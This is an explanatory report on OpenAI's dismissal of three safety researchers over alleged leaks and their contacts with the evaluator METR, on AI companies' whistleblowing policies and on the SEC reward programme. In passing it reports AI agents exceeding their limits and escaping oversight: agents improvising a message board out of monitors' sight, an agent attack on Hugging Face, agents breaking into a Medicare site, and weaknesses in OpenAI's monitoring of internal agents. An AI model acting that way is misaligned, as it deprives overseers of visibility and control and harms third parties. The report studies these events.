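The dismissals seem to have started with a leak. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information published an article about the model's design, which reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI set out to find the source. That month its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

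OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Some of them had sent him disappearing messages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said the researchers' use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

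OpenAI's first statement included none of this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as accusing the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Early press reports said an unnamed outside safety organisation had received the information.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In the same statement, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (also covered by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).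 It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

### What each of them says happened

Much of the three researchers' work was about keeping AI reasoning readable. Before answering, many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which people or other programs can check for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2025 the three co-authored a paper arguing that such checks help detect risks, although they are imperfect and may be fragile.

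Korbak had investigated why models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor, so he knew a lot about the subject of the leaked article. That would have made him an obvious suspect, but it also made him someone an outside evaluator would particularly want to talk to. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

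Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but his account is mainly about his effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues write that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

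Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She was a programme manager who co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI had given her the access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

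All three deny leaking to The Information. They say they had no reason to, because the article undermined their attempts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. That is plausible, but a leak can also put public pressure on a company, so outsiders can't infer much from the researchers' apparent lack of motive.

The table sets the two accounts side by side, with the evidence that outsiders would need to choose between them.

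| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | The three broke clear policies | OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along | The policies in force that summer |
| What did they mishandle? | Sensitive company information | They do not believe they went outside the mandates of their jobs | The information, and who received it |
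| Did contact with evaluators lead to the dismissals? | The reason was a breach of trust, not safety concerns or speaking out | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them that it did | Its specific reasons for dismissing each person |
| Did they leak Astra's design? | It reportedly suspected them, but has not publicly accused them | No | The findings of its leak investigation |
| Did they share a memo written for the board? | No public statement | This is a rumour, and OpenAI never raised it with them | Whether the memo played any part |

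The two sides' claims about the rules could both be true. OpenAI may have had a clear rule about which messaging apps staff could use but no settled rule about what they could tell METR. In that case, the three may have broken the messaging policy while reasonably believing they were allowed to talk to METR. The question would then be whether the breach was serious enough to justify dismissal, which depends on what they sent.

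### Who decides what an evaluator may hear

When METR asked OpenAI for transcripts, a staff member disclosed them as part of their job, since the company had invited the request and wanted it answered. This kind of disclosure doesn't require a right to warn, but it does require the company to keep its word.

An employee with no role in the investigation who tells METR something on her own initiative is making a disclosure outside her job. A contact person might tell METR the same fact, but this employee has only her own judgement that sharing it is justified, and her confidentiality agreement forbids it. A public warning is also clearly outside a contact person's duties, and it goes further because it reaches competitors and attackers as well as evaluators, and nobody can take it back.

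Korbak and Balesni say everything they did was within their jobs, while OpenAI's position implies that some of it was not. METR's investigation shows how easily an employee can overstep. OpenAI researchers mentioned the models' habit of improvising message boards, a topic outside the agreed scope, and their remarks appeared in METR's report even though OpenAI had the right to redact. Nothing public connects these remarks to the dismissals, but a researcher answering METR's questions could not have known whether the company would see the answer as useful background or as a breach.

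One option is to leave the decision to the written agreement between the company and the evaluator. An agreement can set dates and topics, but it can't list every fact that will turn out to matter, and evaluators often learn what to ask only from the previous answer. A manager could approve each answer instead, which would be safer for the company but very slow. If every follow-up question had taken a day to clear, METR's investigators would have completed about five rounds in their six days at OpenAI.

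Letting the employee decide what to share is faster but relies heavily on that person's judgement. Balesni says that he removed sensitive details, and he may well have been careful. But the two sides may disagree about which details are sensitive, and a safety researcher may not know which remark about a model's design would save a competitor six months of work. Support from senior people doesn't prove that a disclosure was authorised, since an executive can want an agreement with other companies without having approved a particular document. But executives who encourage someone to negotiate limits on hard-to-monitor designs must expect that person to say something about designs.

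The remaining possibility is that the company decides afterwards which answers were acceptable, as the three believe happened to them. This is the worst arrangement for evaluators, because staff then have good reason to say as little as possible, and an evaluator may never notice what is missing.

A company could avoid most of this by naming someone who can authorise answers on the spot, keeping conversations with evaluators in an approved, recorded channel, and promising not to punish honest answers given there. The record would protect the company from leaks and the employee from false accusations. Korbak and colleagues made a simpler request, that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about the three researchers or the information it says they mishandled.

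### Trust and security

OpenAI had good reasons to take a suspected leak seriously. Details of a new model's design are the sort of information competitors want most. The company was also dealing with another security scare. Free Press Journal reports that someone had been arrested a few weeks earlier over the alleged bugging of a room where OpenAI's executives met.

Disappearing messages make a suspected leak harder to deal with. If an employee sends a document by company email, security staff can see what was sent and limit the damage. Once messages have disappeared, staff have to assume the worst or take the sender's word. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it also deletes evidence that might have cleared the three researchers. Asking employees to unlock personal phones is also intrusive, especially when the phones may contain things other people shared in confidence.

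Safety is also a reason for strictness. In 2024, Joshua Achiam worried that product teams would shut out safety researchers they could not trust, and the same worry applies to evaluators. An executive who thought METR's visits led to leaks would show METR less, and the public would learn less as a result.

OpenAI's silence about the details is only weak evidence that it lacked good grounds for the dismissals. Employers seldom publish their reasons for dismissing staff, because doing so could expose other employees or lead to a lawsuit, and here it might reveal the information the company wants to protect. It is harder to see why OpenAI could not give the three a full explanation in private. Korbak says that he received nothing in writing, and the letter describes accusations that the three heard only as rumours.

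In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, published in Fortune on 12 October, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own behaviour. They write as people who have worked inside a frontier lab and help AI whistleblowers. They emphasise the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed the White House accord, which pledges outside evaluation, and OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later. The commentary also cites the slow disclosure of the Hugging Face and wiki episodes, and later reports of agents breaking into an Australian Medicare site and affecting US government websites.

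This record is a fair reason not to take OpenAI's word on trust, but it doesn't establish what the three researchers sent or to whom. A company that is slow to admit its own failures may still be right about a leak. Another criticism is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. But a company can honestly promise evaluators access while insisting on deciding who provides it. A broader and stronger criticism is that, under a voluntary scheme, the company chooses what evaluators see and can dismiss employees who share information with them. This would be a problem even if OpenAI were right about all three researchers.

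Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. That had not obviously happened by late October. METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, after testing it with Redwood Research for three weeks. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR had not checked this. The tests had ended on 11 August, well before the dismissals, so the report provides little evidence about access since then. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The terms of those contracts, particularly on who may speak to the assessors and about what, will be better evidence of their access.

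### Why outsiders cannot establish the motive

The same question had arisen in January, when OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The radio station KFGO described the product as AI erotica on ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied that her dismissal was connected to her objections. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

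The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because safety staff routinely raise objections. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive objects to a launch every eight weeks. If the company dismissed her on a random date for an unrelated reason, there would still be a 50% chance that the dismissal came within four weeks after an objection. If a retaliating company always acted within four weeks, that timing would be twice as likely under retaliation as under coincidence. Someone who had thought there was a one-in-five chance of retaliation should raise that to one in three, which justifies asking questions but falls well short of proof.

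It would be more informative to know how OpenAI has handled similar complaints about employees who never criticised a launch. If it dismissed them, its explanation is more believable, and if it only warned them, retaliation is more likely. Only OpenAI has those personnel files, and it has a legitimate reason not to publish them, because the male colleague also has an interest in privacy.

People can also make a true accusation for a bad reason. A manager who resents a critic may look for misconduct by her and find some. The same concern applies to the October dismissals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. If investigators start with people known for such views, they will find the rules those people broke and miss the same breaches by everyone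 else. It would help to know how many other employees OpenAI asked to unlock their phones, and whether any of them also used Signal for work and kept their jobs.

The October case is simpler in one respect, because OpenAI openly gave Korbak and Balesni's contacts with outside organisations as a reason, if the two have accurately reported what the company told them. The disagreement is then more about whether those contacts were allowed than about a hidden motive. OpenAI could sincerely deny punishing anyone for speaking out, meaning that it objected to how they had shared information and not to their opinions.

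In a whistleblower case, a court could order OpenAI to produce the files and shift the burden of proof to the company, but only if the employee had made a protected disclosure. Someone who answers a private nonprofit's questions at their employer's request doesn't look much like a whistleblower. Stronger evidence that Korbak was just doing his job may therefore make it harder to describe what he did as a warning.

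An earlier case suggests waiting may not clarify much. In 2024, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what information either had leaked. Aschenbrenner has since said he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

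The remaining staff can become more careful without knowing why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Those who believe OpenAI may conclude that contact with evaluators is dangerous if the paperwork is wrong, while those who believe the researchers may conclude that it is always dangerous. Either group might decline interviews with METR. OpenAI can reassure the first group by explaining the rules, but it would have to say more about the dismissals to reassure the second.

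### Petitions and resignations

Employees can say some things publicly without revealing secrets. The largest example at OpenAI is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition whose title refers to controlling the speed of AI development. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Only eleven current and former OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 letter.

A petition of that size is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is not limited to a few discontented people. It also gives the signatories some protection, because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of staff. Because so many people signed, Wang's connection with the petition is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed her. But the 394 signatures can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence, because the signatories may have seen the same test results or heard about them from the same colleague, and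 some may have signed because their friends did. A regulator also can't tell from the number of signatures which model to inspect.

An employee usually gives up more by resigning than by signing an open letter, so a resignation is more convincing evidence that the person means it. Joe Benton, Josh Engels and David Robinson all resigned from AI companies in 2026. Several senior people left OpenAI's safety and ethics staff in the same year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; and Achiam, who had by then become the company's chief futurist. It also mentions Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. So many departures in one area suggest that something may be wrong, but people also leave because of a reorganisation, a better offer or exhaustion,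 and outsiders can only guess at the reason unless those who leave explain it.

Even when a researcher explains her resignation well, outsiders can judge her reasons only if the facts are already public. One OpenAI researcher resigned after two years and wrote in the New York Times of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. Her readers could look at the advertising plans and decide whether they agreed. A researcher who resigns over an unreleased model can say that she is frightened, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic, but she cannot describe the test result that frightened her. She also stops seeing new results when she leaves, so her knowledge soon goes out of date, and the company loses one of the people most likely to object to the next launch.

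In June 2026, the engineer at OpenAI could have signed a petition calling for slower development, or resigned and said that the company was taking too many risks. Both would have been lawful and would not have broken her confidentiality agreement, but no one would have learned about the message board from either.

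## The companies' own reporting channels

The engineer could say much more inside OpenAI, because her confidentiality agreement doesn't stop her from describing the message board to the company's compliance staff, who can get access to the logs. Whether a report would do any good depends partly on the company's rules for handling it, and most AI companies do not publish theirs in full.

### What five companies promise

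In October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from January and is 13 pages long, up from three. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for powerful models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, described this as a partial publication in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and Anthropic does keep a broader internal policy.

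Google DeepMind and xAI have no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Google has a general code of conduct that tells staff how to raise concerns. Meta has a whistleblower policy that only its personnel can read, and summarises it in its code of conduct. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions the subject only by listing "Employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of incidents.

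The table compares the five companies. The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely largely on the institute's ratings and on what the companies told it, and cover evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy? | Yes | In part | None found | Summary only | None found |
| Who may use it | Staff, interns, contractors; former staff in the EU | People working for Anthropic | Employees and extended workforce | Meta personnel | Employees |
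| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Breaches of its safety policy; the internal policy adds breaches of law and company rules | Matters under Google's code | Matters under Meta's code; rules for AI risks in development | Imminent threats to public safety; a wider scope by its 2025 survey answers |
| Who receives reports | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, a hotline | Several channels, one with an outside provider | Several channels, one for reports about executives | For AI risks, the governance function and two senior AI officials (planned) | Several internal channels, by its 2025 survey answers; government agencies for imminent threats |
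| Anonymous? | Yes, with follow-up messages | Yes, with follow-up messages | No anonymous two-way channel found | Yes, under the planned AI rules | Nothing found |
| Reply promised | Misconduct: receipt in 2 business days, update in 30 days. AI safety: notice when the review ends | No deadline found | No firm deadline found | No deadline found | Nothing found |
| Regulators | Free to report without telling OpenAI | Right to report explained | Right to report explained | Right to report mostly explained | Allowed for imminent threats |
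| The public | Limited protection, described only for the EU | No protection found | Protected as a last resort, by its survey answers | No protection found | Nothing found |

OpenAI's policy covers an engineer better than most whistleblower laws do. She only needs a reasonable belief that a safety concern deserves more attention, even if nobody has broken a law.

But the policy protects reports outside the company only when they go to government bodies, and METR is not one. The institute gave OpenAI zero out of ten for protecting reports to outside AI safety organisations, while Anthropic and Google got full marks. The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so OpenAI did have a written rule that could apply to the Signal messages of the three researchers it dismissed in October. The policy doesn't explain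 what staff may tell an evaluator the company has invited in.

### The engineer's report, step by step

Suppose the engineer makes her report on 27 June, the day a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board. Under the policy, the report would go through these steps.

1. She raises the matter with colleagues, since the policy says safety concerns are often best discussed in the course of normal work. They tell her the tests can go on. The policy asks her to consider whether they decided in good faith and after real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Many people would stop here.
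2. She writes to the Integrity Line, a hotline that the Compliance team manages, without giving her name.
3. Compliance classifies the report. She knows of no broken law or company rule, so it counts as an AI safety concern and not as misconduct. The policy promises the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update only for misconduct.
4. Compliance consults experts on the subject. The people who know most about the tests may be the same on-call staff who thought there was no need to stop them.
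5. Compliance and the experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they think so, the matter can end there, as a business or policy decision. If not, they may take it to senior leadership, to an internal safety advisory group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
6. Compliance tells her that the review is over. The policy promises no reasons and warns that she may not be satisfied.

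OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, but the question in step 5 is the right one for this incident. A compliance officer who asked whether the responsible leaders knew about the message board might have put them in touch with the team that had seen it in late May.

It would have had to happen quickly, because the attack on Hugging Face began 14 days after the alert. Even if the 30-day deadline had applied to her report, OpenAI could have met it by sending an update on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended.

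### What "verifiably anonymous" would require

In their second principle, the signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, so an anonymous hotline alone would not have satisfied them. OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, had opened in April 2024, two months before they published the letter, according to the web page that introduces the company's *Raising Concerns Policy*.

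A channel is verifiably anonymous if the person using it can check, without trusting the company, that nobody can identify her. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata", the technical traces that a message leaves, but an employee can't confirm this by reading the policy. She would want an outside operator, a published audit of the software and of what the operator may hand over, and a way to write from her own device. The operator would also need to know that she works at the company without learning who she is. For example, each employee could draw a sealed one-time code from a box, which would prove only that the sender works at the company.

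Software cannot hide a report's contents, and a small team can often guess the author from them. If eight people know about the message board and only two have objected to it in meetings, managers will suspect those two. Answering a follow-up question can reveal a detail that only one of the two knew. OpenAI's advice to try normal discussion first makes the author easier to guess, because the colleagues who told the engineer not to worry would remember the conversation.

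OpenAI's hotline is further from the letter's proposal in who receives reports. The compliance team receives them all and decides whether to tell the board's committee about them. Staff may contact a regulator separately, but no independent expert organisation receives reports.

### The case for going inside first

The strongest reason to report internally is speed, because the people running a test can stop it in minutes. A regulator who heard from the engineer in June would first have had to ask OpenAI what the message board was, and OpenAI's staff would have understood the answer sooner.

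An internal report can also include full details, such as transcripts and the model's name, without giving a competitor or an attacker anything useful. If the engineer has misunderstood, perhaps because another team has already isolated the agents, someone can correct her that afternoon. The same mistake in a newspaper could harm the company and make people less willing to believe the next warning.

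Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the SEC's 2021 report on its reward programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter at work. The figure covers only people who later went to the SEC, so it shows that they were willing to try internal channels but can't show how often those channels work.

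### The case against relying on it

A complaint about a company's leaders may reach those same leaders. If the engineer's concern were that executives had rushed the tests, Compliance might escalate it to those executives. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisory group, so a report could fail even if it convinced the group. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove that power. Meta plans to send all reports of AI risks to its Chief AI Officer, among others.

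AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy describes no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders and no way to appeal. The institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. The policy supports AIWI's reading, because it lists no route to the board that bypasses Compliance. AIWI had sent OpenAI criticisms of the earlier version, which OpenAI said it was already revising. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations.

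Reporting internally can also be dangerous for the employee, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his formal warning suggests. AIWI adds that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, since standard American contracts let technology companies dismiss staff at will. It also relays the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. OpenAI has given Compliance the central role, but AIWI could not tell how independent it is of the legal department.

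AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they will make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if reporting externally is equally risky.

The engineer can still reasonably use the hotline, but she has good reason to talk to an independent lawyer first, as AIWI recommends. She also needs to be free to go to a regulator without waiting for the company's answer, which OpenAI's policy allows on paper.

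### Do staff use and trust the channels?

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy plainly provides for it. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for two reply deadlines that the policy sets only for misconduct, and without those points the average would fall by 0.8. Google's score depends on survey answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read.

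A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored fairly well, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

Evidence from staff is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One former insider said managers would automatically hear about anyone who took training on it. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" more than outright dismissal for using official channels. AIWI campaigns on this issue. It gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, so its findings show that some staff distrust the channels but not how many.

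*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82 percent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. The study doesn't cover hotlines, but OpenAI's policy relies on ordinary discussion to bring most safety concerns to light. If people keep quiet in meetings, the engineer's report is most likely to fail at its first step.

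Researchers know more about hotlines in other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That may be because the reports exposed problems early, or because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws. EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, surveyed over 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money to misconduct, a third traced more than 80 percent of the loss through their reporting channels. However, fraud is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model, and stopping it usually saves a company money, whereas stopping a launch costs money.

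AIWI's campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first and then evidence of how well the channels work. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes such evidence, but in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The number of reports would be hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean that little goes wrong or that staff are afraid to report. AIWI also suggests publishing the share of people who left the company after making a report, which would be more informative.

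## Paying for tips: the US securities whistleblower programme

An employee who reports her company to a regulator may lose her job and struggle to find another in the same industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people, sometimes several million dollars, when their tips lead to large penalties for breaches of securities law. Beri and Baker want a similar programme for AI.

### From tip to award

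Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the banking crisis. It could apply, for example, to an accountant who discovers that her employer is inflating its revenue.

1. She sends the SEC a form describing what she knows. She must declare under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of her knowledge, as a law firm's guide, Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program*, explains.
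2. If she wants to stay anonymous, a lawyer signs and files the form for her. The SEC then knows only the lawyer's name, but it can require hers when she claims an award, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *How to File Claims Anonymously As An SEC Whistleblower*.
3. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. Interviewing witnesses and reviewing documents can take them several years.
4. The SEC brings a case and obtains an order for the company to pay more than $1 million. Smaller cases earn no award.
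5. The SEC posts a notice of the case on its website, and she has 90 days to apply.
6. The SEC awards her between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects.

Awards come from a fund that Congress set up and that is financed by lawbreakers' penalties. The awards therefore take no money from defrauded investors, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower* guide to the process.

If the company has to pay $20 million and the SEC collects $15 million, the accountant's award will be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. Since December 2020 the SEC has normally paid the full 30 percent when that is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, so she can probably expect $4.5 million. If a colleague also helped, they share the award.

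A whistleblower is paid only if the SEC collects money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted the whistleblower an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

For larger awards, the SEC weighs how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Employees don't have to report internally first, but doing so can raise the percentage. Waiting too long or taking part in the wrongdoing lowers it. The information must also be original and provided voluntarily, so the accountant may lose her claim if she comes forward only after the SEC has asked her about the matter.

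Dodd-Frank also bars employers from punishing people for tipping off the SEC. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, this protection has covered only people who reported to the SEC, so the accountant would not have it if she had told only her managers. Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's exit agreements allegedly broke, is part of the same programme.

### What the SEC has paid

*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The total was up from just over $60 million for 48 people the year before, but well below the $255 million for 47 people in fiscal year 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024).

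These totals depend heavily on a few large cases. The biggest award so far, $279 million in May 2023, was more than the SEC's total awards for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 combined. Payments can also stop for months. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal year 2026.

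By the end of fiscal year 2024 the programme had awarded $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*. Awards in the two years since have raised the total to about $2.4 billion. Since no award can exceed 30 percent of the money collected, the cases behind these awards must have brought in around $8 billion or more. Whistleblowers should not get credit for all of that, because the SEC might have uncovered some of the frauds without them.

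Most tips do not lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, of which some 12,000 came from two people. The remaining 15,000 or so work out to roughly 300 for each award. This ratio is only a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances, because the awards were for tips sent years earlier. Of the people whose award applications got a final decision that year, 48 succeeded and 275 failed. Common reasons for refusal were that investigators had never received the information or had not used it.

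Future awards may be smaller because they depend on the penalties the SEC is winning now. Orrick (2026) put these at about $2.7 billion for fiscal year 2025, excluding one exceptionally large old fraud and money that other proceedings had already covered. In fiscal year 2026 the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion, or $860 million excluding the part that another case had covered.

### How employees can deter a company

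Paying whistleblowers could make companies behave better even if nobody sends a tip, because a company deciding whether to hide a danger has to consider how likely an employee is to reveal it.

Suppose *n* employees know about the danger, and each independently reports it with probability *q*. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 50 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 39 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 64 percent.

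| Chance that each person reports | 8 people know | 50 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 15% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Suppose that hiding the danger saves the company $100 million and that exposure would cost it $200 million. At a 39 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost of hiding the danger is about $79 million, so the company gains by hiding it. At 64 percent, the expected cost is $127 million, so the company does better to disclose it. The reward changes the company's decision even though, on average, 49 of the 50 employees would still say nothing.

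The calculation assumes that many people know. If only eight do, each would need a 12 percent chance of reporting for the chance of at least one report to reach the same 64 percent. In late May 2026, perhaps few people outside one internal team knew about the message board at OpenAI. Rewards could also lead companies that fear tips to restrict information internally.

People also don't decide independently. If one dismissal frightens a whole company, everyone there becomes less likely to report. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody dares to report, and at the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 2 percent, but the average chance that a company has at least one report falls from 64 to 44 percent.

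Employees may also wait for each other to report, a problem the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains *b* if at least one person reports, but whoever reports loses *c*, so reporting is worth *b* − *c*. If each of *n* employees reports with probability *q*, waiting is worth *b* multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others reports, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, reporting and waiting are worth the same, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

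If the cost is 60 percent of the benefit, the chance of a report is 64 percent when two people know and 41 percent when fifty do. Telling more people makes a report less likely, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. A reward that reduces the net cost to 40 percent of the benefit would still raise the chance of a report among fifty people to 61 percent. The SEC's rules also discourage waiting, since a colleague may supply the important information first.

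### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker examined how much employees suffer for reporting and why they do it anyway. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the higher one.

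They found that employers or others had retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, though it helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility, benefited most clearly, receiving $2.5 million from the settlement.

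Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, because whistleblowers may describe their own motives generously. At least 87 percent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive. The only one who may have acted purely for money was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

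The low figure for money is weak evidence of whether rewards work, because only four of the thirty used a legal process that could have paid them. Moral motives are also common where money is available. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could claim 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovered. The whistleblowers' three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported health problems caused by stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

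Half of the thirty people took their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent took their last one outside. This suggests many internal reports failed, at least in cases that later became famous. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased because it includes only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so the true share who want anonymity is probably much higher than 13 percent. Retaliation may be overrepresented, because a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet inquiry, but the sample also leaves out people whom threats silenced before anyone heard of them.

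The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, 17 victims of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 percent. The study is good evidence that prominent whistleblowers face a serious risk of retaliation, but an AI engineer cannot use it to estimate her own risk.

### Who uncovers fraud, and whether rewards help

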